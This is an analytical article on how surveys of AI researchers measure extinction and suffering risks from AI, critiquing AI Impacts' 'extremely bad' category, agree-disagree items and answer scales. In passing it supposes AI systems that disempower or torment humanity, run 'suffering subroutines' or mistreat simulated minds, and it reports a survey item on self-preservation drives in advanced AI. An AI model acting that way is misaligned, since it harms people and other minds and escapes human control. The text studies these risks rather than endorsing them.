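# Surveying experts on extreme AI outcomes, including suffering risks

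## Suffering risks and the limits of answer scales

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Researchers who study the long-term future developed the idea in the 2010s, mostly with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. They presented it alongside the older idea of existential risk, which covers human extinction and other ways humanity could permanently lose its future. Over the same years, several groups began surveying AI experts about how badly the technology might turn out. The experts agree or disagree with a statement, give a percentage, or pick a point on a short rating scale. All of these scales are bounded, with a fixed lowest and highest response. Outcomes far worse than extinction fit them poorly, because they usually fall into the same answer category as extinction or into none.

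### What counts as a suffering risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He divides such risks into four classes, of which only human extinction requires that humanity die out. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the feasible maximum. In flawed realization, they reach it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, they reach it in good order but later lose everything. Disempowerment, the permanent and severe loss of human control over humanity's future without extinction, fits most naturally under flawed realization. The exact boundary of existential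 risk is still open to argument. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether the definition should be based on lost potential or on lost expected value.

Definitions of suffering risks (s-risks) agree that the suffering must be vast, but they compare it with different baselines. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the past as its baseline, requiring severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016, revised 2019) requires suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the future suffering that one should expect and could do something about. If the future will hold enormous suffering anyway, an event could cause more suffering than all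 of history and still be minor by the second definition. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude above today's level. It therefore excludes present-day animal farming, although Baumann regards that as a small-scale model of how an s-risk could arise. None of these definitions gives a numerical threshold, so two experts who both accept the concept may set quite different minimums for what counts as an s-risk.

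Sotala and Gloor also distinguish three outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a huge population lives in hellish conditions, and their suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. A mostly happy future can still meet this description. In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber mostly happy lives at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true over the whole of the future.

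Some suffering risks are not existential risks. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, describes s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks, with an exception. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters were full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential, and so not as an existential catastrophe. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, give a more lopsided example, in which an event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. The event is an s-risk even though only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, but it is not an existential risk in any serious sense.

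A suffering risk can therefore come true whether humanity is thriving or extinct. Althaus and Gloor point out that futures without humans could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. An AI that displaced humanity might leave the universe lifeless or fill it with minds that suffer. Both outcomes count as human extinction, so an expert who reports "10% extinction" could mean either.

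Those minds need not be human or even biological. Sotala and Gloor describe "suffering subroutines", worker programs that a superintelligence equips with something like pain because pain is an efficient way to guide behaviour, and "mind crime", in which an AI runs simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious and then mistreats or deletes them. Daniel worries that the first sentient machines could be unable to communicate in language, so their makers would cause them to suffer without noticing. Baumann adds animals, which could, for example, suffer from hunger and disease on other planets if wild nature spread there. How much weight an expert gives these cases depends partly on what they think a mind needs in order to suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that if simple algorithms can suffer, there could be vast numbers of such cases, but if suffering requires something as narrow as a specific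 kind of self-model, they would be rarer. A survey question about what happens "to humanity" leaves out most of these victims.

### Probability, severity and expected severity

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which introduced the term "existential risk", distinguishes three features of a risk. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each individual would fare, and probability is the best current subjective estimate of how likely the outcome is. Scope and intensity together make up severity in the broad sense, which is how bad the outcome would be if it happened. Daniel describes an argument that he calls flawed because it ignores probability: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He replies that s-risks are by definition the worst in scope and severity, but the definition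 doesn't make them probable.

To calculate expected severity, one multiplies each possible outcome's probability by its severity and adds up the products. Baumann (2017) uses a version of this when he measures a risk's seriousness as its scope times its probability.

Suppose extinction has a badness of 1, and two experts estimate the probability of extinction and of worse outcomes. Expert A assigns a 5% probability to extinction and 0% to any worse outcome. Expert B assigns 4% to extinction and 1% to an outcome 100 times as bad.

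| | Extinction (badness 1) | Worse outcome (badness 100) | Reported as "extremely bad" | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Expert B | 4% | 1% | 5% | 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.04 |

A and B both answer 5% when a survey asks for the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome. But B's expected severity is nearly 21 times A's, and about 96% of it comes from the one percentage point on which they differ. They would probably also have different priorities. Daniel gives the toy example of a guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts down after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, so A would hardly care about it, but it would prevent suffering that lasts longer than that, so B might rank it near the top. Disaster shelters, by contrast, lower the chance of extinction but, to a first approximation, don't change how good the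 future is if humanity survives.

### The factor of 100

The 100 is not a measurement. Its assumptions are easier to see using three of the kinds of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished in 1946. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so "twice as much" has a meaning. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists the hardness of minerals as ordinal, temperature in Celsius as interval, and length and temperature in Kelvin as ratio. Statisticians have long disputed the scheme, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object in particular to using it to guide the design of statistical software, but the rough distinction is enough for severity. A rating from "not bad" to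 "extremely bad" is ordinal. Multiplying it by a probability makes sense only if equal steps in the rating are equal steps in badness, which nobody has established. "A hundred times as bad" also requires a true zero for badness.

The position of zero on the scale is a choice. If extinction scores 1, zero has to be some future that goes tolerably well, and badness is the shortfall from that future. Sotala and Gloor, for illustration, instead give a mostly happy life a score of +1, never existing 0, and a mostly unhappy life −1. An empty universe then scores 0 and a hellish future scores below 0, so the hellish future can't be scored as 100 times as bad as the empty one.

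If extinction is still scored at 1, B's expected severity is 0.04 + 0.01*k*, where *k* is the factor by which the other outcome is worse. Ethical theories disagree widely about *k*. Classical utilitarians, as Sotala and Gloor describe them, treat very good and very bad scenarios as symmetrical, so 10^20 miserable lives are as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. Compared with a future of 10^20 happy lives, extinction loses all of that happiness. A miserable future of the same size loses it too and adds an equal amount of misery, so it is twice as bad. With *k* = 2, B's expected severity is 0.06 and A's is 0.05, so the dramatic gap is gone. For *k* to be 100 again, the misery would have to be 99 times as large as the happiness lost through extinction.

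Other views imply a higher *k*, or none at all. Some people hold that it matters to make people happy but not to create happy people. For them, extinction is bad mainly because those now alive would die, and 100 may be far too low. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering at the level of torture, so perhaps no finite *k* is high enough. Someone who thinks in terms of rights may see no reason to add up lives at all. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness that, by a person's values, can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. They regard estimates of the ratio of future happiness to suffering as meaningless unless the estimator states this rate. Baumann likewise leaves the ranking of s-risks and existential risks to moral judgements about population ethics, the branch of ethics that deals with how many people there should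 be and how well off they should be. The dispute continues in Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), which weighs astronomical suffering against extinction and against missing positive value, partly because measures against one of these may make another more likely.

So A's zero for worse outcomes is also ambiguous. A may think a hellish future is practically impossible, or may think it quite possible but not agree that anything could be worse than extinction. The first is a belief about the world and the second is a value judgment, and the 5% figure doesn't distinguish between them.

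### Four ways in which bounded scales fail

The worst category on a severity scale includes everything beyond some threshold. Statisticians call this censoring, which means we know that a value lies past a limit but not how far past. For example, a household survey with a top bracket of "over $200,000" puts a surgeon and a billionaire in the same category. In the AI Impacts surveys, machine learning researchers assign percentages to five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The probabilities are on a ratio scale, since 10% is twice 5%, but severity is recorded in five ordered categories, the last of them open-ended. Coding the categories from 1 to 5 and taking an average doesn't solve this, because replacing the 5 with 500 would preserve the order but change the average. Censoring does no harm if the aim is only to learn how likely experts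 think an outcome at least as bad as extinction is, but it matters when comparing priorities, as with A and B.

Agree-disagree items have a different problem, which is that one answer combines judgements of probability, severity and confidence. Given the statement "AI could bring about an outcome worse than human extinction", one respondent may strongly agree because she thinks the probability is 30%, and another because he thinks it is 0.1%, which is enough for "could" to be true. A respondent who finds the idea plausible but has no confidence in her own view may choose "neither agree nor disagree". Someone may strongly disagree because he considers such outcomes very improbable, or because he thinks nothing is worse than extinction. Respondents also tend to agree with whatever a statement asserts, a tendency called acquiescence that survey researchers have documented for more than five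 decades. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues randomly assigned people in representative samples to different versions of the questions. Agree-disagree items produced answers of much lower quality than items whose response options named the quantity being measured, such as degrees of likelihood for a question about likelihood. The study covered ordinary survey topics, not AI catastrophe, though it is hard to see why the format would work better for a less familiar topic.

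Percentages avoid that confusion, but whole-number percentages are coarse near zero. An expert who believes there is a 0.4% chance of the outcome 100 times as bad as extinction will round it to 0. This removes 0.004 × 100 = 0.4 from the expert's expected severity, eight times A's entire expected severity. Bostrom considers much smaller differences in risk. Taking 10^16 future lives as a conservative estimate of the loss from extinction, he calculates that reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Whole percentages cannot express differences that small, whether or not one accepts his valuation.

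How much rounding matters for suffering risks depends on how probable they are, and their proponents do not rest the case on minute probabilities. Daniel argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI. Baumann argues that they could come about in many unrelated ways, so their total probability may be appreciable even if each scenario is improbable. If so, rounding is a bigger problem for a survey that asks about each scenario separately. Ten mutually exclusive scenarios at 0.3% each add up to 3%, but a respondent who rounds each one reports zero ten times. A finer scale would solve only part of the problem. Bostrom warns that when an analysis yields an extremely small probability, the chance that the analysis has a hidden flaw can easily be larger than that probability. An expert could answer 0.0001% on a finer scale, but that figure may be a poor guide to what the expert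 has good reason to believe.

Scales that end at extinction have no proper category for worse outcomes. If the steps count deaths, and the last step is the death of everyone, then a future in which eight billion people survive in permanent torment scores zero. The respondent can misclassify it as extinction, understate it by choosing a milder category, or leave it out. Bostrom's 2013 chart has this limitation. Its severity axis runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, with death under crushing. In a note, he says the axis could be extended to "hellish" severity, since on some theories of value certain states are much worse than death, but he doesn't explore the possibility. Sotala and Gloor add this category, with extended torture followed by death at the personal level and a "global hellscape" at the level of civilization. Health economists also use scales that extend below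 death, setting death at zero and giving some states of illness negative values.

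## The AI Impacts surveys and the answer "extremely bad"

The most widely quoted figures on how badly AI researchers think AI might turn out come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 it has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, inviting people who had recently published at top AI venues. Most of the questions are about timing, such as when a robot will fold laundry as fast as a clothing store employee, but since the first round it has also asked about the long-run consequences of advanced AI.

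### Five outcomes and one example

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asks respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% among five kinds of impact: "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

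The question comes from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran among four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It also asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, and they gave the two bad ones a combined probability of about one in three. But it labeled the worst outcome "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", which is closer to a definition, at least for respondents who know the term. AI Impacts instead used human extinction, which everybody understands, and presented it as an example by writing "e.g."

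From an example, respondents learn one outcome that belongs in the category, but not how bad an outcome must be to qualify. One respondent may count only outcomes at least as bad as extinction. Another may treat extinction as the worst outcome in the category and also include a war that kills a billion people, or a permanent world dictatorship. A third may put the war and the dictatorship under "on balance bad", which the wording also allows, since an outcome can be bad on balance by any margin. The category also has no upper limit on severity, so outcomes worse than extinction are counted together with extinction, and the two experts in the earlier example would again give the same answer.

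The example given for "extremely good", rapid growth in human flourishing, is also much less extreme than the one for "extremely bad", extinction. A researcher might expect such growth from cheap energy and a few good vaccines. This could partly explain why researchers give "extremely good" more probability than "extremely bad". They could also just be optimists, and the survey results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

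### The four rounds

| Fielded | Recruited from | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | two machine learning conferences | 352 | about 21% |
| 2022 | the same two conferences | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports first-round median answers of 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". These add up to only 80%, although each respondent's numbers had to add up to 100%. Each median is the middle answer for a single outcome, so the five figures together don't describe any one person's view.

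The 2023 round has the most detailed published results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) again found a median of 5% for "extremely bad", with a mean of 9%. Of the respondents, 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. Some 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists still gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to "extremely good". In all, 64% put some probability on both extremes. This matters a lot for comparing severities, because most respondents spread their probability over the whole range, and a large part of it falls in the two extreme categories, which have no upper limit on how good or bad the outcome could be.

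AI Impacts fielded the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which it analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues used to select participants.

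### The extinction questions

In 2022 AI Impacts added questions that name the bad outcome directly. Grace and colleagues explain that they wanted to clarify what people had in mind when they assigned probability to "extremely bad". For the new questions, respondents had to estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There were two versions in 2022 and three in 2023, which differ in the cause or the period. The survey software showed each respondent one version at random, which survey researchers call a split-ballot design. Because the assignment was random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the wording rather than the people.

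| What the respondent gives a probability for | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| "Future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

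In both years, the probability in the second row was higher than the one in the first. This is inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. A group could also use an obedient AI to build a virus, for example.

The 2022 difference could be due to chance. The means differed by 4.8 percentage points, but the samples were small and the answers varied widely, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points. In 2023 the difference shrank to 3.2 points, but the samples were much larger, so the standard error is only about 1.2. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and the 2022 gap was in the same direction, so the wording almost certainly affected the answers.

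It might have done so in at least two ways. In experiments, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The phrase "human inability to control" AI systems gives respondents a story, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of their own. Alternatively, some respondents may have misread the question about control, taking the loss of control as given and estimating how likely it would then be to end in extinction. That probability is larger than the one the question asked for, so their answers would not have been incoherent.

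The medians also exaggerate the gap. The median doubles from 5% to 10%, but the 2023 mean rises by only a fifth. People who answer in percentages favour round numbers, so a median tends to stay at one round number and then jump to the next. The same caution applies to the fourth round. Portfolio reports a median of 10% for the general wording in 2024, up from 5% in 2023, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording; in 2024, 51% did across all three wordings together. When the share is that close to half, a shift of a few percentage points can move the median from 5% to 10%.

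### What respondents may have meant

In 2023, nearly all respondents answered both the five-outcome question and one of the extinction questions. The medians were close, at 5% for "extremely bad" and 5% or 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace and colleagues think this might mean that most of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" was for extinction or something like it, rather than for lesser disasters.

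The means fit this reading less well. A respondent who regards both extinction and permanent disempowerment as extremely bad should give the "extremely bad" box at least as much probability as she gives those two outcomes. If anything, she should give it more, because the five-outcome question is conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving and the extinction questions aren't. Yet in 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the means for the three extinction questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%. The two measures also moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2023, when the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% and the mean for the general extinction question rose by half a percentage point.

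The answer format may explain part of this. Respondents have to divide 100% among five boxes, each of which starts at 0 in the 2022 questionnaire, so someone who uses up the percentage points or loses patience before the end leaves the last box low. The extinction question has only one box, which starts empty. Some researchers may also not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. A person who expects AI systems to run the world permanently and kindly could report a high probability of permanent disempowerment and still put most of the 100% on the good outcomes. The survey has no follow-up question that would identify such people.

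AI Impacts concedes most of this in its *FAQ* on the surveys' method, where Grace lists among the weaknesses that it is "not entirely clear" which extremely bad outcomes respondents imagine. She deliberately made the extinction questions broader than extinction because she was interested in anything that effectively ends humanity's story, whether or not everyone dies. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She suspects it may be a small part. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about things other than extinction.

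The answers are therefore good evidence that many AI researchers take seriously an outcome roughly on the scale of extinction, but weak evidence about extinction itself.

### Disputes over the method

Critics have objected most to the response rate. In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and they may have been more worried than those who didn't. AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fell as more people were invited, to around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A comparable recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

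A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so the more useful part of the reply is about who took part and why. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered payment, generally $50, which gives people without strong opinions a reason to answer. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, so roughly 10% at most were professional AI safety researchers.

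AI Impacts' best argument is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about these impacts gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about it, so an influx of activists can't explain the 5%. The argument is weaker against the opposite possibility, that researchers who find the whole subject silly stayed away. With 85% of the answers missing, no calculation can rule this out. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, but only twelve out of many thousands did, too few to settle the question. Two of them said they wanted, among other things, to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

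The known differences between groups could have biased the results in either direction. In 2023 women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also somewhat less likely to respond, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher, so a balanced sample might have been more worried for that reason.

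Framing is a more serious problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "full of contradictions", and the answers about timing include some striking ones. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked the same about every occupation, they gave 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The 2024 round had a similar gap, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Answers also depended on which blank respondents filled in. When they gave a year for a set probability, the 50% date was 17 years away, and when they gave a probability for set years, it was 34 years away.

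Grace and colleagues don't dispute any of this. They say that such large effects suggest the answers to any one question are not an accurate guide. They therefore ask in several ways, publish all the results and, for the dates, average over the framings. They argue that the extinction finding is robust because four differently worded questions gave medians of 5% or 10%.

The four questions get similar answers despite their different wording. But all four ask respondents to type a percentage into a box, with no other risks for comparison, so this agreement is weak evidence of how people would answer in another format. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower (six orders is the difference between 5% and one in twenty million) when the question came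 with examples of very improbable events and asked for an answer of the form "1 in X".

This leads to a third objection, that people who say "5%" may only mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts answers that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. The objection also doesn't explain the many answers of 10%, 20% or 50%. Respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, but if the objection were right, one would expect them to have come across other small probabilities and lowered their answers. AI Impacts adds that Karger and colleagues' finding is so far a single result, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are better.

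The first of these replies defends the median convincingly. In a footnote, AI Impacts also admits that many of the answers of 0% and 1% would probably be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. It correctly considers this irrelevant to the median and almost irrelevant to the mean. It would matter more for outcomes far worse than extinction, where a fraction of a percent lost to rounding can outweigh everything else in the answer. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the lower quartile of the 2024 answers at 1%, so at least a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less, where whole percentages are too coarse.

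Hanania's own complaint is about the spread of answers. The quartiles are 1%, 10% and 25%, which he takes to mean that "the field can't agree on anything". On that view, a median mostly hides disagreement, and it is odd to build an argument on it. If one wants a single probability for the group and gives each respondent equal weight, the right figure is the mean, which in 2023 was 16%, more than three times the median. But the mean depends heavily on the minority who gave very high numbers, which is usually why people prefer the median.

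AI Impacts doesn't claim that the figure is a reliable forecast, and Grace and colleagues stress that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. AI Impacts gives two reasons for publishing it anyway. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys disprove this whatever the exact numbers are. Second, governments that choose between speeding up and regulating a technology are already relying on a guess about the future, so they may as well know the guesses of people who understand the technology. Both reasons are sound, and both would still hold if the median were 2% or 15% instead of 5%.

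Journalists have reported the results less carefully. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, left out disempowerment, whereas AI Impacts' own summary had said "human extinction or similar". The article then described a 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity, which combines the median of the general question with the wording of the loss-of-control question, whose median was 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a later use of the general question, in which researchers put it to 241 AI language models. They caution that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect published expert polls, so the apparent agreement between the models and the surveyed researchers adds nothing to the evidence.

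### Outcomes worse than extinction in the questionnaires

No question in the 2022 questionnaire separates outcomes worse than extinction from extinction itself. Only the five-outcome question and the two extinction questions ask respondents for the probability of such disasters. AI Impacts added a third extinction question in 2023, but it differs only in the period it covers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as otherwise nearly identical to the earlier ones. The published 2016 results and press accounts of the 2024 round give no indication of an additional question.

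Here is where four different futures would end up if respondents took the wording literally.

| Future | Five-outcome question | Extinction questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and leaves the universe lifeless | "extremely bad" | counts as extinction |
| AI kills everyone and fills the universe with minds that suffer | "extremely bad" | counts as extinction |
| AI keeps billions of people alive in permanent torment | "extremely bad" | counts as disempowerment |
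| People stay in control and flourish while vast numbers of artificial minds suffer | "extremely good" | does not count |

The first three futures are indistinguishable in the data, except that a respondent might hesitate over the third, because permanent torment is so much worse than extinction that it may not count as "similarly" severe. The fourth is the most awkward because the five-outcome question is about the impact on humanity, and humanity does very well in that future. Some respondents would no doubt refuse to call it good, but they would have to depart from the question's wording to do so. A suffering risk of this kind could therefore raise the figure for the best outcome on the scale.

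Respondents could draw finer distinctions only in the 2022 questionnaire's optional comment boxes, which came after the five-outcome question and again after the extinction questions. The boxes asked how they had interpreted the question and which considerations mattered to them. AI Impacts has read some of these comments and noticed that a number of people mentioned outcomes about as bad or as disempowering as extinction. It has not reported how many, if any, described outcomes worse than extinction.

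## Agree-disagree and concern ratings of AI catastrophe

Many surveys have AI researchers agree or disagree with a statement about catastrophe, or rate how much concern it deserves, instead of estimating its probability. These questions take seconds to answer, and the results are easy to report, for example that a third of researchers think AI could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. Working out what the respondents believe from their answers is much harder.

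### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who completed it, the analysis includes the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. About 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. The sample therefore probably leans toward people who follow online arguments about AI.

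One of the 32 statements called it "plausible" that the "decisions" of AI systems "could" lead, before the end of this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as" a full-scale nuclear war. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option. They could also opt out, for instance by calling the question ill-posed, and the published percentages exclude those who did.

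Overall, 36% agreed at least weakly. The share was 46% among women and 53% among people who identified as underrepresented minorities in the field. For comparison, 73% found it plausible that AI automation would change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The statement drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some thought the comparison to nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected to the word "decisions", arguing that people choose an AI system's training data, design and uses, so its decisions are ultimately made by people. Michael and colleagues infer from the first complaint that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about negative impacts of AI. That is right for negative impacts in general, but because the statement uses "plausible" and "could", people can agree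 with it without thinking a catastrophe is likely, so 36% may well overestimate how many do think so.

The following made-up respondents take the wording literally.

| What the respondent believes | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% chance that AI wipes out humanity this century | disagree | too improbable to be plausible |
| 20% chance that AI systems cause an accident this century that kills a million people | disagree | not severe enough |
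| 30% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but only after 2100 | disagree | too late |
| 10% chance that terrorists use AI this century to build a virus that kills billions | disagree | people made the decision |
| 2% chance that AI causes a disaster this century about as bad as nuclear war | agree | plausible and just severe enough |
| 20% chance that AI creates suffering this century that is far worse than extinction | agree | plausible and more than severe enough |

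The respondent who expects a 30% chance of extinction next century is presumably far more worried than the one who gives a 2% chance to a disaster like nuclear war, but only the second agrees with the statement. The last two respondents agree equally, although one has in mind something vastly worse. "At least as bad as" sets a minimum severity but no maximum, so the statement censors severity in the same way as the "extremely bad" category in the AI Impacts surveys.

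The comparison to nuclear war is also vague, since one researcher may think of a few hundred million deaths and another of a nuclear winter that starves most of humanity. The time limit makes the question harder to apply to suffering risks. If AI systems made a decision in 2090 that led to a thousand years of suffering, it is unclear whether that would count as a catastrophe this century.

About a third (32%) of those who expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world also agreed that a catastrophe was plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that these respondents may think the potential benefits outweigh even a threat to civilization. Another possible explanation is that they consider a catastrophe plausible but unlikely. The survey didn't ask for probabilities, so it can't show which explanation is right.

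### Whether researchers should be concerned

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses a survey to study why experts' views differ so much. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. He used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety work from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned these into nine statements. Respondents rated the statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") before and after reading a short text. The table gives the ratings from before the reading, with some statements shortened. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defines as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

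| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
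| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

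Every mean in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one seventh, so these figures, which look dramatic, probably come from seven people.

Field treats the 77% as a point of consensus. Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible. A researcher may think that talk of a 50% chance of doom in the public debate is wildly exaggerated, put the chance at 2%, and still think 2% is enough to be concerned about.

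The statement about concern is a claim about professional duty. People can agree with it because they think a catastrophe is likely, because they think it is unlikely but would be terrible, or because they think engineers ought to worry about the safety of whatever they build. They can disagree because they consider the matter a job for governments. The statement also doesn't define "catastrophic". When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent complained that people look for it in rogue AI rather than in slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality. Because agreement depends on both probability and severity, it is closer to a judgement of expected severity than of probability. But each respondent sets their own threshold for agreeing, and the scale stops at "strongly agree", so someone who thinks a few colleagues should look into the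 problem can give the same answer as someone who thinks it outweighs everything else in the field.

Field argues that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. The reading experiment also gives the theory little support. Respondents read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that avoided existential risk, and their opinions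 barely changed whichever text they read, though a single short text is a weak test.

One of the nine statements bears on suffering risks. 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs may be or become moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, and 21% disagreed. Most respondents are therefore open to the idea that AI systems could be victims. The statement doesn't cover how many AI moral patients there might be, how badly they might fare or how likely any of this is, and the statements about catastrophe don't mention them.

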